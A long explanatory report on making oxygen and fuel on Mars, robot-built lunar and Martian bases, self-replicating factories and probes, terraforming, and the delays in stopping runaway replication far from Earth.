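A crew would need far more oxygen for the rocket home than for breathing. When NASA announced MOXIE's first run in April 2021, it estimated that launching four astronauts from Mars would take 25 tonnes of oxygen and 7 tonnes of fuel. The four would breathe perhaps one tonne of oxygen in a year.

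The flight schedule explains why mission planners often allow about fourteen months to produce it. If a cargo ship takes nine months to reach Mars and the crew leaves Earth at the next opportunity, 26 months after the cargo, 17 months remain. Three of those would go on clearing the site and setting up the plant. Fourteen months is about 10,200 hours, so the scale-up is:

- 25,000 kg ÷ 10,200 hours ≈ 2.45 kg of oxygen an hour
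- 2.45 kg ÷ 0.012 kg ≈ 204 times MOXIE's peak output

If the plant stood idle a tenth of the time, it would have to be about 227 times as productive as MOXIE. Even if it split every molecule of carbon dioxide it took in, it would need 6.7 kilograms of the gas an hour, which fills about 350 cubic metres on Mars.

MOXIE drew roughly 300 watts, nearly three times what Perseverance's battery supplies, so the rover had to store energy before each run. Scaling that power up 204 times gives about 61 kilowatts. The chemical reaction requires only about 12 kilowatts at that scale, and MOXIE used much of the remaining power for pumping and heating. A larger plant would lose proportionally less heat, so its demand should fall between the two figures.

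Making an oxygen plant run longer may be harder than making it bigger. In its first run, MOXIE warmed up for two hours and then made about 5.4 grams of oxygen in an hour, according to MIT News. At 6 to 12 grams an hour, its lifetime total of 122 grams would take only 10 to 20 hours to produce. The full plant would have to work 500 to 1,000 times as long, with dust in its filters and nobody to change them. It would also have to cool the oxygen to about −183 °C and keep it liquid until the crew left. MOXIE released its oxygen instead of storing it, and JPL says the next step is a full-scale system that can liquefy and store the gas.

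Making oxygen on Mars could reduce the mass that has to be sent from Earth. NASA estimated that a plant able to make the 25 tonnes would weigh about one tonne, though its power supply would add several more. Jeffrey Hoffman, a former astronaut who helped lead the MOXIE team, told MIT News that a crew must bring computers, spacesuits and habitats from Earth, but should make oxygen on Mars if it can.

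The Moon has no air, but its soil is more than 40 percent oxygen by weight. The oxygen is bound in minerals, and most methods of releasing it need temperatures of about 900 °C or more. NASA and several companies have extracted oxygen from imitation lunar soil on Earth.

### Adding water and fuel

With water as well as carbon dioxide, a plant on Mars could make the fuel too. It would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane and more water, which it would recycle. The overall reaction is:

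CO₂ + 2 H₂O → CH₄ + 2 O₂

Making 7 tonnes of methane would take about 16 tonnes of water and also yield 28 tonnes of oxygen. That is slightly more oxygen than the rocket needs, so a base with a good supply of ice would not need a scaled-up MOXIE. The methane step has worked in space, where a reactor on the International Space Station used it from 2010 to recover water from the carbon dioxide the crew breathed out.

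Robots would first have to dig up the water. They could get 16 tonnes from 32 tonnes of ground that is half ice. The dry soil that Curiosity heated in its oven contained about 2 percent water, so robots would have to dig and heat 800 tonnes of it to get the same amount. NASA's 2009 reference plan for a Mars mission avoided this problem by bringing methane from Earth and making only oxygen on Mars. The oxygen would come from the Martian air, which is available at every landing site and is much simpler to pump than water is to mine.

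Larger rockets would need much larger propellant plants. SpaceX's Starship holds well over 1,000 tonnes of methane and oxygen, nearly four fifths of it oxygen. Filling one on Mars would take more than 30 times as much oxygen as filling NASA's small ascent rocket. To make that much in fourteen months, a plant would have to produce oxygen at over 6,000 times MOXIE's rate.

### Building a shelter against radiation

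Martian soil is the cheapest radiation shield on Mars. Röstel, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Subsurface Radiation Environment of Mars and Its Implication for Shielding Protection of Future Habitats* that roughly 1 to 1.6 metres of ground would cut the dose to 100 millisieverts a year, less than half the dose on the surface. Covering just the roof of a modest 100-square-metre shelter with 1.5 metres of soil would take about 225 tonnes, more than 20 times what NASA wants its excavator to move in one mission.

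The shelter must above all resist bursting, because air at normal Earth pressure would push up on the roof about twelve times as hard as the soil would press down in Martian gravity. It must also hold up the soil if the air leaks out, which is most likely when nobody is there to patch the hole.

An inflatable shell resists bursting because it is strongest in tension, and it packs into a small space for the flight. An inflatable room has been attached to the International Space Station since 2016. Robots could inflate a similar shell and pile soil over a frame around it. Alternatively, they could print walls in layers from local material. The construction company ICON printed a 158-square-metre house in Houston, and four volunteers lived in it for 378 days in 2023 and 2024 to simulate a Mars mission. But the printer worked indoors with concrete made for use on Earth, and people installed the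 doors, wiring and plumbing. On Mars, water in such a mix would freeze or evaporate before the walls set, so engineers are also testing melted soil and soil bound with plastic.

### Keeping an empty base in repair

In February 1985 the Soviet space station Salyut 7 lost power while nobody was aboard. A faulty sensor had stopped its batteries from charging, and ground controllers lost contact before they could correct the problem. Two cosmonauts flew up that June, docked by hand and found the station frozen inside. They fixed it by connecting the batteries directly to the solar panels, a simple repair that nobody could have made from Earth.

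An empty habitat on Mars would face the same danger for much longer. Small faults can spread from one system to another. For example, dust on a solar panel can reduce the power supply, so a heater switches off to save energy, a water pipe freezes and bursts, and the leak damages the electronics below. A crew might have heard a pump change its tone or noticed a damp wall on the first day. Software has to rely on sensors, and must distinguish a broken pump from a broken sensor when a reading looks strange.

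The Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats institute, led by Purdue University, was founded with NASA funding in 2019 to study such chains of failure. Its researchers built computer models in which a habitat's structure, power supply, air and robots affect one another, and linked them to physical test equipment. They can simulate a meteorite strike, for example, and follow its effects through the whole base. They aim to decide in advance which faults to prevent, which to tolerate for a while, and which a robot must repair at once. A second air pump may be more useful than a sophisticated robot, because the software only has to switch it on.

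Some repairs will still need hands, and NASA developed its humanoid robot Valkyrie partly for this work. Cohen writes in *NASA robot completes 10-year mission* that the agency expected robots like it to prepare and maintain Martian sites before crews arrived. Valkyrie is 1.8 metres tall, weighs about 125 kilograms and has a human shape so that it can use doors, tools and passages made for people. One of the robots spent ten years at the University of Edinburgh, where researchers worked on its balance, grip and navigation.

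Valkyrie is still far from working alone. A photograph published with Grimm (2026), in *Reliable Robots*, shows the robot lifting a bag while a man behind it appears to direct its movements with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. Like other teleoperation, this could work slowly on the Moon but not on Mars.

NASA is therefore also testing robots that take a general command and work out the details themselves. Its iMETRO test site at the Johnson Space Center in Houston reproduces parts of lunar and Martian bases. РБК-Україна's *Колонізація не лише для людей*, a Ukrainian news report based on NASA's account, describes a recent test with software from the company PickNik. A robot arm found a spacecraft hatch, turned the latch, opened the heavy door and moved cargo inside without step-by-step control. NASA's engineers concluded that future bases should have larger handles and brighter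 lighting, which would help robots as well as astronauts.

Opening a hatch is an advance because a robot must be able to get through a door to repair what is behind it. But the arm worked on equipment in good condition, while a repair robot would have to handle parts that have bent, frozen or come loose. Even if it succeeded 99 times out of 100, it would fail about ten times in 1,000 operations, and any of those failures could leave a door jammed open.

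The robots will break down. Robonaut 2, a NASA humanoid, arrived on the space station in 2011 to take over simple chores. It developed electrical faults after astronauts fitted it with legs, and NASA brought it back to Earth for repair in 2018. A Martian base would need several robots that can repair one another and a stock of common parts.

### Deciding that a crew may leave

NASA's 2009 plan required the return rocket's oxygen to be ready before the crew left Earth. Under this rule, a failure of the oxygen plant would cause an expensive delay, whereas a failure after the crew had left could strand them on Mars. The signal delay would not be a problem, because the people deciding whether to send the crew could study months of data first. They would want separate evidence for each important claim, such as the oxygen tank's pressure, the tank's weight and a photograph of the gauge, so that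 one faulty sensor could not mislead them.

A successful trial run would not prove that a base is reliable, because an unreliable one could pass by luck. Suppose that serious failures happen at random at a constant rate. A base that averages one every 4.7 months would have a 5 percent chance of running for fourteen months without any, and about a 97 percent chance of at least one during a 500-day stay.

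Running four identical units side by side would give stronger evidence. If none failed in fourteen months, the same 5 percent standard would rule out failure rates higher than about one per unit every 19 months. Long tests on Earth and the Moon could add more evidence. But no affordable trial can show that nothing will break during the crew's stay, so the base also needs spare units, and the crew needs tools and enough supplies to survive a long repair.

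A site on the Moon can meet a lower standard before people arrive, because astronauts could finish a half-built base themselves and, with a working spacecraft, could be back on Earth in about three days. Once a crew is on its way to Mars, fuel limits and the motion of the planets usually prevent a quick return.

### Current plans for lunar construction robots

Kovac reports that NASA aims to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. A space executive interviewed by Gerut put the additional funding at $20 billion over seven years.

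SpaceX's plan for lunar satellite factories is more ambitious and much less certain. On the earnings call of 4 August 2026, Musk told investors that the company would land "a lot of tonnage on the moon". *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) quotes him as saying that robots would expand manufacturing there, making it possible to build the electromagnetic launcher. Wall and Cantrell both guess that the robots will be Tesla's humanoid Optimus.

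According to Gerut, the company's regulatory filings describe machines that would mine lunar soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon and turn them into satellites, while computer chips and some other materials would still come from Earth. The factories would therefore not have to copy themselves. Matthews, who once worked at SpaceX, expects fully robotic plants that arrive in pieces. He warns of sharp, electrically charged dust and of temperatures on a single piece of equipment that can range from about −180 °C to above the boiling point of water.

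SpaceX only recently made the Moon its first destination. In a post reported by Quartz, Musk said the company had "already shifted focus" to a self-growing lunar city, which he thought possible in less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. His economic argument rests partly on the Moon's weak gravity. Matthews estimates that launching material from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth. But fuel is a small part of the cost of a rocket launch, so the saving would depend mostly on how cheaply a lunar factory could be built and run.

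By October 2026 no part of the factory was on the Moon. Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026) reports that Starship, the rocket the plan depends on, had completed its first paying mission, putting 26 communications satellites into Earth orbit. Musk says SpaceX now launches about 2,500 tons a year and is working towards a million tons a year, a 400-fold increase. A video of Optimus robots building a lunar base has circulated online, but Infobae traces it to a seller of Tesla accessories. SpaceX has built remarkable rockets but has often missed its dates, so the plan is best read as a statement of intent.

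### Changing a whole planet

Terraforming means altering a planet's climate and air until people could live outdoors. A base can succeed with a few hundred tonnes of equipment, whereas terraforming would require industry on a planetary scale and would affect all of Mars at once.

The traditional idea for warming Mars was to release its frozen carbon dioxide, which would trap heat and melt more of the ice. Jakosky and Edwards (2018), in *Inventory of CO₂ available for terraforming Mars*, added up the gas in the polar caps, soil and known minerals. They concluded that the accessible supply would raise the air pressure to only about 2 percent of Earth's and warm the planet by less than 10 °C. Melting ice across Mars would take about 60 °C of warming and roughly 50 times as much gas. Deeply buried minerals may hold more carbon dioxide, but releasing it would mean mining and heating rock over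 vast areas.

A newer proposal would warm Mars without thickening its air much. In *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (2024), Ansari, Kite and colleagues modelled metal rods about nine micrometres long, smaller than most glitter. The rods would let sunlight through and block much of the heat rising from the ground. In the model, releasing 30 litres of them per second warmed the planet by more than 30 °C, enough to melt some ice in summer. For the same mass, the method was over 5,000 times as effective as earlier schemes that used greenhouse gases.

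Thirty litres of aluminium a second is still about 2.6 million tonnes a year, roughly 1,000 times the mass that Musk says SpaceX now launches annually. Machines would have to keep mining the metal and making the rods on Mars, because each rod would fall out of the air after about ten years. Nobody has tested how the rods would behave in Martian air. They might clump together, or water might freeze onto them and carry them to the ground.

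Temperatures could start to rise within months of full production, but building the industry would probably take decades. Breathable air would take far longer. *Making Mars habitable* (McKay, Toon and Kasting, 1991) estimated that plants would need about 100,000 years to produce enough oxygen. Until then, people on a warmer Mars would still need an oxygen supply outdoors, and they would also need pressure suits if the air pressure stayed close to today's.

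The most serious objection is that terraforming could destroy any native life. Organisms adapted to cold, dry ground might die when it became warm and wet. Microbes from Earth could spread through the meltwater and compete with them, and today's planetary protection rules could do little to prevent this once much of the planet was suitable for Earth life. Carl Sagan argued in *Cosmos* (1980) that if Mars has life, people should leave the planet alone, "even if the Martians are only microbes". The engineer Robert Zubrin disagrees because he thinks a new home for humanity is worth more than bacteria. McKay has suggested warming Mars for the benefit of its own organisms if they turn out to be unrelated to life on Earth.

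Supporters of the particle method point out that Mars would cool again once production stopped, but this would not bring back an extinct species or remove Earth microbes that had settled underground. *The case for Mars terraforming research* (DeBenedictis et al., 2025) calls for studying the methods and their consequences before anyone decides whether to use them. A search for life would have to come first, and it could never be complete, because any surviving organisms may live kilometres below the surface, far deeper than any machine has drilled on Mars.

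## Can machines in space build copies of themselves, and what would that gain?

No machine has copied itself from raw materials. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, point out that engineers have built small robots that can assemble duplicates of themselves, but only from finished parts that people supplied. A self-copying lunar factory would have to start from soil and sunlight. Several teams have designed such systems on paper, and their designs suggest that machines could make most of their own mass from local rock. The remaining few percent includes electronics and precision parts, which are the hardest to make.

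### NASA's 100-tonne factory

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the lunar factory from NASA's 1980 summer study. A seed factory of 100 tonnes would land on the Moon, and its robots would spend a year setting it up as a disc 120 metres across. From then on it would make 100 tonnes of its own parts each year, enough for one complete copy. Material would move through the factory as follows:

1. Mining robots scrape soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to hoppers at the edge.
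2. Chemical plants separate the minerals with an electric field, then use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other useful elements.
3. The fabrication section casts parts from basalt, iron, steel, aluminium and magnesium, and lasers finish the ones that need a precise fit. A separate line makes electronics.
4. Assembly robots take parts from a warehouse, join them into machines and inspect the results. Mobile robots install the machines at the factory's edge or use them for repairs.
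5. Mining robots dump the waste along the inner side of the pit. Paving robots melt soil into flat slabs on top, and the factory expands onto the new ground.

A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the ground would supply power. A partly buried computer at the centre would run the site, and the mobile robots would use radio beacons to work out their positions.

The stored description of the factory, its equivalent of von Neumann's tape, takes up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on an ordinary memory card. Other figures are much less certain. Freitas and Zachary call 100 tonnes and one year trial values, and their estimates of the power requirement range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. They also found that the seed could not shrink much further without a redesign. For example, it needs two acid plants of 1.25 tonnes each, and such plants become impractical below about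 one tonne.

### What full closure requires

Full closure means that a factory can copy itself without any help from outside. Freitas and Zachary tested closure of materials by calculating how much lunar soil the factory would have to process. For each element n, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory are:

Rₙ = Oₙ ÷ (Iₙ × Eₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. If an element made up 1 percent of the factory and 0.1 percent of the soil, and the plant recovered 93 percent of it, the robots would have to process about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much soil the robots must process.

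| Mix of elements in the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory | Soil per 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| Non-fuel materials used in the United States, simplified list | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| Materials used by US industry, detailed list | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

With any of these mixes, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 percent of each kilogram of a copy. Most of the digging would be for the last few percent. A designer can avoid much of that digging by replacing rare elements with common ones or importing small amounts of the rare ones. Even NASA's mix would require 450 times as much soil per copy as the agency wants its IPEx excavator to move in one mission.

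These figures show that lunar soil contains the right elements, but turning them into parts is harder. Suppose the factory cannot make ball bearings. Adding a bearing machine fills that gap, but the factory may be unable to make some of the machine's own parts. If each missing part leads on average to m more, and m is less than 1, the designers must add a total of 1/(1 − m) parts for each original gap. That is 10 parts if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. If m reaches 1, the list never ends. Industry on Earth shows that the list can end, since its machines make all its other machines, but nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

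The factory must also make each part fast enough. If it makes only one good bearing a week, it cannot copy itself every year when each copy needs 500. Closure also includes power and control, so a factory that made all its own parts would still fall short of full closure if people on Earth had to operate its robots.

Studies from around 1980 estimated that factories in space could supply 90 to 96 percent of their own needs, although these factories were meant to make other products, not copies of themselves. Engineers call the items that must come from outside "vitamin parts", because a small supply of them keeps the system working. Computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments are typical vitamin parts, since they weigh little but require much specialised equipment to make.

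### How imports slow growth

If each factory built one copy of itself a year, the 100-tonne seed would become 1,024 factories after ten doublings, with a total mass of 102,400 tonnes. Freitas and Zachary add the set-up year, so the time from landing to N factories is T = 1 + log₂N years, or eleven years for 1,024.

They also describe a faster growth scheme, in which all existing factories work together on each new one. Output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years. But by then some 12,000 factories would have to finish a new one every 45 minutes, and the formula allows no time for moving parts between them. Crowding could slow growth further. A factory surrounded by its copies has no room for another, so robots would have to carry machines and materials to open ground.

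Imports impose a stricter limit. At 96 percent closure, each copy needs 4 tonnes of parts from Earth. If rockets deliver 100 tonnes a year, the factories can complete only 25 copies a year, however many factories there are. The general rule is:

copies per year ≤ yearly deliveries ÷ (factory mass × (1 − closure))

The number of factories would still double each year for five years, from 1 to 32. In the sixth year, the 32 factories would have the capacity to build 32 copies but parts for only 25, so the total would reach 57 and then rise by 25 a year.

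| Closure | Imports per copy | Most copies per year | Doubling fails in | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 | Year 5 | 76 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 | Year 6 | 157 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 | Year 8 | 428 |
| 100% | None | No import limit | Never, in this model | 1,024 |

The table assumes that parts left over from one year cannot be used the next. Storing them would raise the 96 percent result to 251 factories, because ten years of deliveries contain enough parts for 250 copies. Growth would still become linear, but later.

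Partial closure is still very useful. At 96 percent, every tonne of imported parts yields 25 tonnes of factory. Dependence on imports also lets people on Earth slow or stop the factories' growth by withholding parts, which full closure would prevent. For a project that needs 100 factories, 96 percent closure might be good enough, and making the last parts on the Moon would take enormous effort for little benefit. Full closure matters most for projects that need thousands of factories, or for machines too far away to receive deliveries.

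### Starting with crude machines

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose a way to avoid launching a complete factory. The first machines, too few and too simple to copy themselves, would build a larger set of cruder machines from poor lunar alloys, and each later generation would improve on the previous one. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working up to the present, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

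| Generation | New products | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | All from Earth | Teleoperation, or people at a lunar base |
| 2, in two stages | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | A few simple components made on the Moon | Teleoperation |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% made on the Moon, chips from Earth | Teleoperation with trials of autonomy |
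| 4 | Advanced materials, machines for making chips | 95% made on the Moon | Close supervision |
| 5 | Computer chips, complete robots | 99% made on the Moon | Loose supervision |
| 6 | All necessary materials and parts | 100% made on the Moon | Nearly full autonomy |

The second generation of machines would weigh 2.5 times as much as equivalent machines from Earth, because their weaker metal would have to be thicker. Metzger and colleagues don't call their system a "self-replicator", because no single site would have to contain everything. For example, one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few factories supply chips on Earth.

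People quote three different launch masses for this plan, 8, 12 and 41 tonnes, and all three have a basis in the paper:

- The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes, which rounds to 8. It includes 2 tonnes of power equipment, five excavators, chemical and metal plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots.
- The total launched over the whole programme is 12 tonnes if the machines work at half their maximum rate. The result is 156 tonnes of lunar industry with 60 robots.
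- The total rises to 41 tonnes if the machines work at full speed. More electronics and robot parts have to come from Earth, but the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

The plan therefore needs more than the first 8-tonne delivery. Metzger and colleagues also calculated that if the robots were three times slower at assembly, the total would rise to about 83 tonnes, unless the programme took longer.

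The first set is much lighter than NASA's seed. The 1980 study allowed 12 tonnes for paving robots, 4.4 tonnes for mining robots and 4 tonnes for robots that assemble and repair. Metzger's five excavators together weigh less than half a tonne. He and his colleagues base their lower figures partly on newer excavators they had tested on Earth.

They estimated that sending 12 tonnes would cost about half a billion dollars at the launch prices of the time. This covered only the launch to low Earth orbit of the cargo and the means to carry it on to the Moon. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 480*, roughly estimates that landing 12 to 41 tonnes with SpaceX's Starship would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion, including refuelling flights. Neither figure includes developing the machines or paying the people who would operate them. Wages could be substantial, because if each of 100,000 robots needed one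 operator around the clock, the project would employ at least 300,000 people. The later generations would therefore need real autonomy.

The calculation is also sensitive to a few optimistic assumptions:

The model assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed, each generation could take up to ten years. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) puts the first set's yearly output at 24.5 tonnes at 0.5 kilograms an hour and 4.9 tonnes at 0.1. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in metal, which would be faster.

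The machines are supposed to run 70 percent of the time, and only the polar ridges get enough sunlight for that. In the model, reducing their running time to 40 percent cut growth by more than a factor of ten.

**Ice.** Plastics and rubber need carbon, which would come from ice at the lunar poles. No machine has yet mined any of it.

Metzger and colleagues describe their model as very rough. It shows that modest launches could lead to a large industry if the machines worked as assumed, but it cannot show that the machines would work that way. They also predict that the industry could use more energy than the United States within 11 years after the start-up phase. The industry would have to triple every year to do this, a rate no industry on Earth has sustained on anything like that scale.

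### A probe that copies two thirds of itself

Borgue and Hein designed a probe that would make only part of each copy itself. The probe, weighing about 70 kilograms, would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble them with a robotic arm. It would make 47 kilograms of each copy, which they round to 70 percent of the mass, and carry the other 23 kilograms from Earth, including computers, sensors, radios and solar cells. It could therefore make only as many copies as it had sets of these parts on board.

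By one estimate, launching a self-replicating probe would become cheaper than launching ordinary ones after about 17 copies, or after four at 90 percent replication.

The 70 percent figure overstates the benefit of replication, because 45 of the 47 kilograms are equipment for mining and printing. An ordinary exploration probe without this equipment would weigh 25 kilograms. Replication thus saves 2 kilograms per copy, and a fleet would need about 24 probes before these savings made up for the extra mass of the first one. The 47 kilograms also appear to include motors and wiring that Borgue and Hein list elsewhere as imports, which would reduce the saving further. Their probe would be a good way to test mining and printing in space, but it would have to replicate more of its electronics and instruments to make exploration cheaper.

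The probe could not leave the Solar System either. It relies on sunlight, and asteroids contain too little uranium to fuel a reactor easily. Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that such a probe could fly within ten years. They named AI as one of the main obstacles to anything larger, since software would have to manage mines and factories without help. AI has improved greatly since then, but no robot has run even a small mine and factory unaided.

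### Printing a motor but not a computer

The engineer Alex Ellery and his group at Carleton University in Canada are trying to make the parts themselves. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery argues that 3D printing could lead to a universal constructor, a machine that can make any physical product, including itself, given the right instructions, materials and energy. He regards the RepRap, a cheap 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts, as a step towards this. But people have to assemble each new RepRap and supply its motors and electronics.

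Ellery's group therefore started with motors, which drive almost every moving part of a robot, printer or drill. The group printed the parts of a direct-current motor and assembled them. The motor worked, but it performed poorly because the printed coils held too little wire. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* also mentions repeat experiments at Carleton with a fully printed motor. The work shows that a printer can make the parts for a working motor, though not yet one good enough for heavy work.

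Electronics are a bigger obstacle. By 2022 the group had not printed any active computing devices, the components that switch or amplify signals. Ellery said in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* that making modern solid-state electronics would be "virtually impossible on the moon". He proposed vacuum tubes, the glass components used in early computers, because they are much easier to make. However, they are large and use a lot of power. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed 27 tonnes, but was far less capable than a modern pocket calculator.

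Carleton University lists the group's more recent work, from 2024, including a reactor for extracting aluminium from lunar soil and 3D-printed parts for shape-changing robots. These are useful steps towards making a robot's body, but neither provides a computer to control it.

### Electronics, wear and repair

Computer chips are the clearest test of whether a lunar factory could reach full closure. Making one requires extremely pure silicon, dozens of chemicals, almost dust-free rooms, and lithography machines, which project tiny circuit patterns onto the silicon. The most advanced lithography machines each weigh more than 150 tonnes, which is more than NASA's whole seed factory. A lunar factory could use much simpler chips, and Metzger and colleagues plan to build basic lithography machines with chips from Earth. Their third generation would still have to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment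 first, for building clean laboratories.

It would be easier to keep importing chips. In Metzger's first set of machines, electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tonnes, or 5 percent. Earth could easily supply enough for a few dozen sets. At the same proportion, however, 40,000 tonnes of lunar industry would contain around 2,000 tonnes of electronics. Importing only the bare chips would postpone the problem, but Metzger and colleagues found that even these would eventually become too expensive to launch if growth remained exponential.

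Wear receives less attention in the designs, although it could prevent growth altogether. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* gives the basic condition that machines must replicate faster than they fail. If each factory builds one copy a year but a fifth of the existing factories wear out annually, the population grows by a factor of 1.8 a year and reaches about 357 after ten years instead of 1,024. If copying takes ten years, as it might with slow printers, the same rate of wear makes the population shrink.

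Metzger and colleagues allow for wear by assuming that most machines are retired after each two-year generation. This is cautious, but their model does not track individual breakdowns, and one missing part can stop an entire production line. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* emphasises that a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of motors or electronics. A factory that produces hundreds of tonnes of metal a year might therefore still stop for lack of a few grams of sensors.

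Measuring instruments wear out as well. A factory needs accurate gauges to make good parts, and even more accurate instruments to check the gauges. Ellery expects precise measurement and regular calibration to keep later generations accurate. Factories on Earth use the same methods, but they can send a worn gauge to a specialist laboratory, while a self-sufficient factory would have to build and maintain its own.

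Full closure may still be possible. A whole industrial economy can renew all its machines, and no known law of physics prevents a smaller one from doing so, but it is unclear how small it could be. NASA's design assumes that a complete industry could fit into 100 tonnes. Nobody has built one that small even on Earth, where air, water, spare parts and repair crews are easy to find.

### The economic case

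Ellery's economic argument is that the cost of the first machine is spread over all its descendants. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* treats those descendants as free to the senders.

The saving depends on launch prices. Clark's figures imply a price of roughly $100,000 per kilogram landed on the Moon. At that price, sending 1,024 factories of 100 tonnes each would cost about $10 trillion. With 96 percent closure, launching the first factory and about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts would cost roughly $420 billion. With full closure, only the first factory would need launching, for $10 billion. But if launches became 100 times cheaper, as SpaceX's plans would require, sending all 1,024 factories would cost about $100 billion. Replication would still cut launch costs, but the saving might no longer cover the cost of developing such a difficult machine.

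Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* addresses another problem with long space projects. Investors discount future income because money received later is worth less to them than money now. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, income ten years away counts for 39 percent of its face value. A project that takes decades to pay off can therefore look worthless even if its benefits are large.

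Exponential growth can outweigh this. After ten yearly doublings, the factories' output, discounted at 10 percent a year, is worth about 395 times the first factory's. With 96 percent closure and 100 tonnes of deliveries a year, the figure is about 61. In that case the discounted value of each year's output would start to fall after the fourteenth year, because any constant discount rate eventually exceeds the rate of linear growth.

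The calculation also assumes that each tonne is worth the same however many are produced. The first thousand tonnes of lunar solar cells might sell easily, but a million tonnes would sell for much less per tonne unless demand grew as quickly as supply. Ellery's argument is strongest for a project with a huge and definite need, such as a large fleet of solar power satellites. It gives little reason to build replicating machines for a base that needs three reactors and a few shelters.

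### Copying across the Galaxy

Replication would make the greatest difference for von Neumann probes. The Galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, and sending a separate probe from Earth to each would take as many launches. Starting with one replicating probe, 37 doublings would produce more than 100 billion. If each doubling took 500 years, the copying would take less than 20,000 years, so the probes would spend most of the time spreading across the Galaxy.

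Published estimates of the time needed to explore the whole Galaxy range from about 4 million to 300 million years. A simple model reproduces both ends of this range. In it, probes spread across the Galaxy's width of 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years, and each stops for 300 years to make copies.

| | Fast probes | Slow probes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One tenth of the speed of light | One three-thousandth of the speed of light |
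| Flight time per hop | 100 years | 30,000 years |
| Time per hop, including the stop | 400 years | 30,300 years |
| Total for 10,000 hops | 4 million years | 303 million years |

Copying takes up three quarters of the exploration time for the fast probes, so better factories would speed up the exploration considerably. It hardly affects the total time for the slow probes, which travel at about 100 kilometres a second, six times the speed of Voyager 1.

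Borgue and Hein cite a much shorter estimate, in which probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would produce millions of copies across the Galaxy in about half a million years. The probes could not reach every region in that time, because even without stopping they would travel only 50,000 light years, and the far edge of the Galaxy is about 75,000 light years from the Sun.

All these estimates assume that the probes find suitable raw materials at most of their stops. Ellery considers this likely, because planets can form around stars with as little as a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements. The probes must also survive the flights. The two Voyagers have worked for almost 50 years, but the slow probes would have to restart after 30,000 years in the cold and then build a factory. They would also need another source of power between the stars, where there is no useful sunlight.

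A population of self-copying probes can grow even if many of the copies fail. If each probe sends out two copies and each copy has a 60 percent chance of reaching a star and replicating, the average is 1.2 successful copies per probe, and the population tends to grow. If the chance is 40 percent, the average falls to 0.8 and the population eventually dies out. Even at 60 percent, a population that starts with one working probe has a 44 percent chance of dying out, usually through bad luck in the first few generations. Starting with five working probes would reduce that risk to about 2 percent.

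The economic case is much weaker between the stars than on the Moon. If the probes were fast, people on Earth would receive reports from the nearest stars within decades or centuries, but the rest would arrive over millions of years. Growth would also slow down. If probes spread through the flat disc of the Galaxy at a constant speed, the number of stars reached grows roughly with the square of the time, and a constant discount rate would eventually outweigh that growth. Even at 1 percent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about 1/21,000 of the same benefit today.

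People would therefore need other reasons to send von Neumann probes, even if they settled the dispute over whether to build them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* proposes two reasons, to expand knowledge and to help a civilisation survive after its star dies. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so the second reason leaves plenty of time to test the machines closer to Earth.

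## Could the copies multiply or change beyond what was intended?

Replicating machines could become dangerous without being intelligent, in two ways. They could replicate out of control, or copying errors could build up over many generations until the machines no longer behave like the original. People could notice either failure on the Moon within days and send an order or a repair crew, but the first warning from another star system could take a lifetime to arrive.

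### When the stop order comes too late

Suppose that probes 100 light years away double in number every ten years. Their first report of unplanned copying takes 100 years to reach Earth, and a stop order sent at once takes another 100 years to get back. In those 200 years the probes double 20 times, so each original probe becomes 1,048,576 probes if materials last.

The population grows by a factor of 2^(2d/T) before the order arrives, where d is the distance in light years and T is the doubling time in years.

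| Distance | Report and order take | Doubling every year | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling every 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 350-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.01-fold |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 10⁶⁰-fold | 1 million-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 10⁶⁰²-fold | 10⁶⁰-fold | 16-fold |

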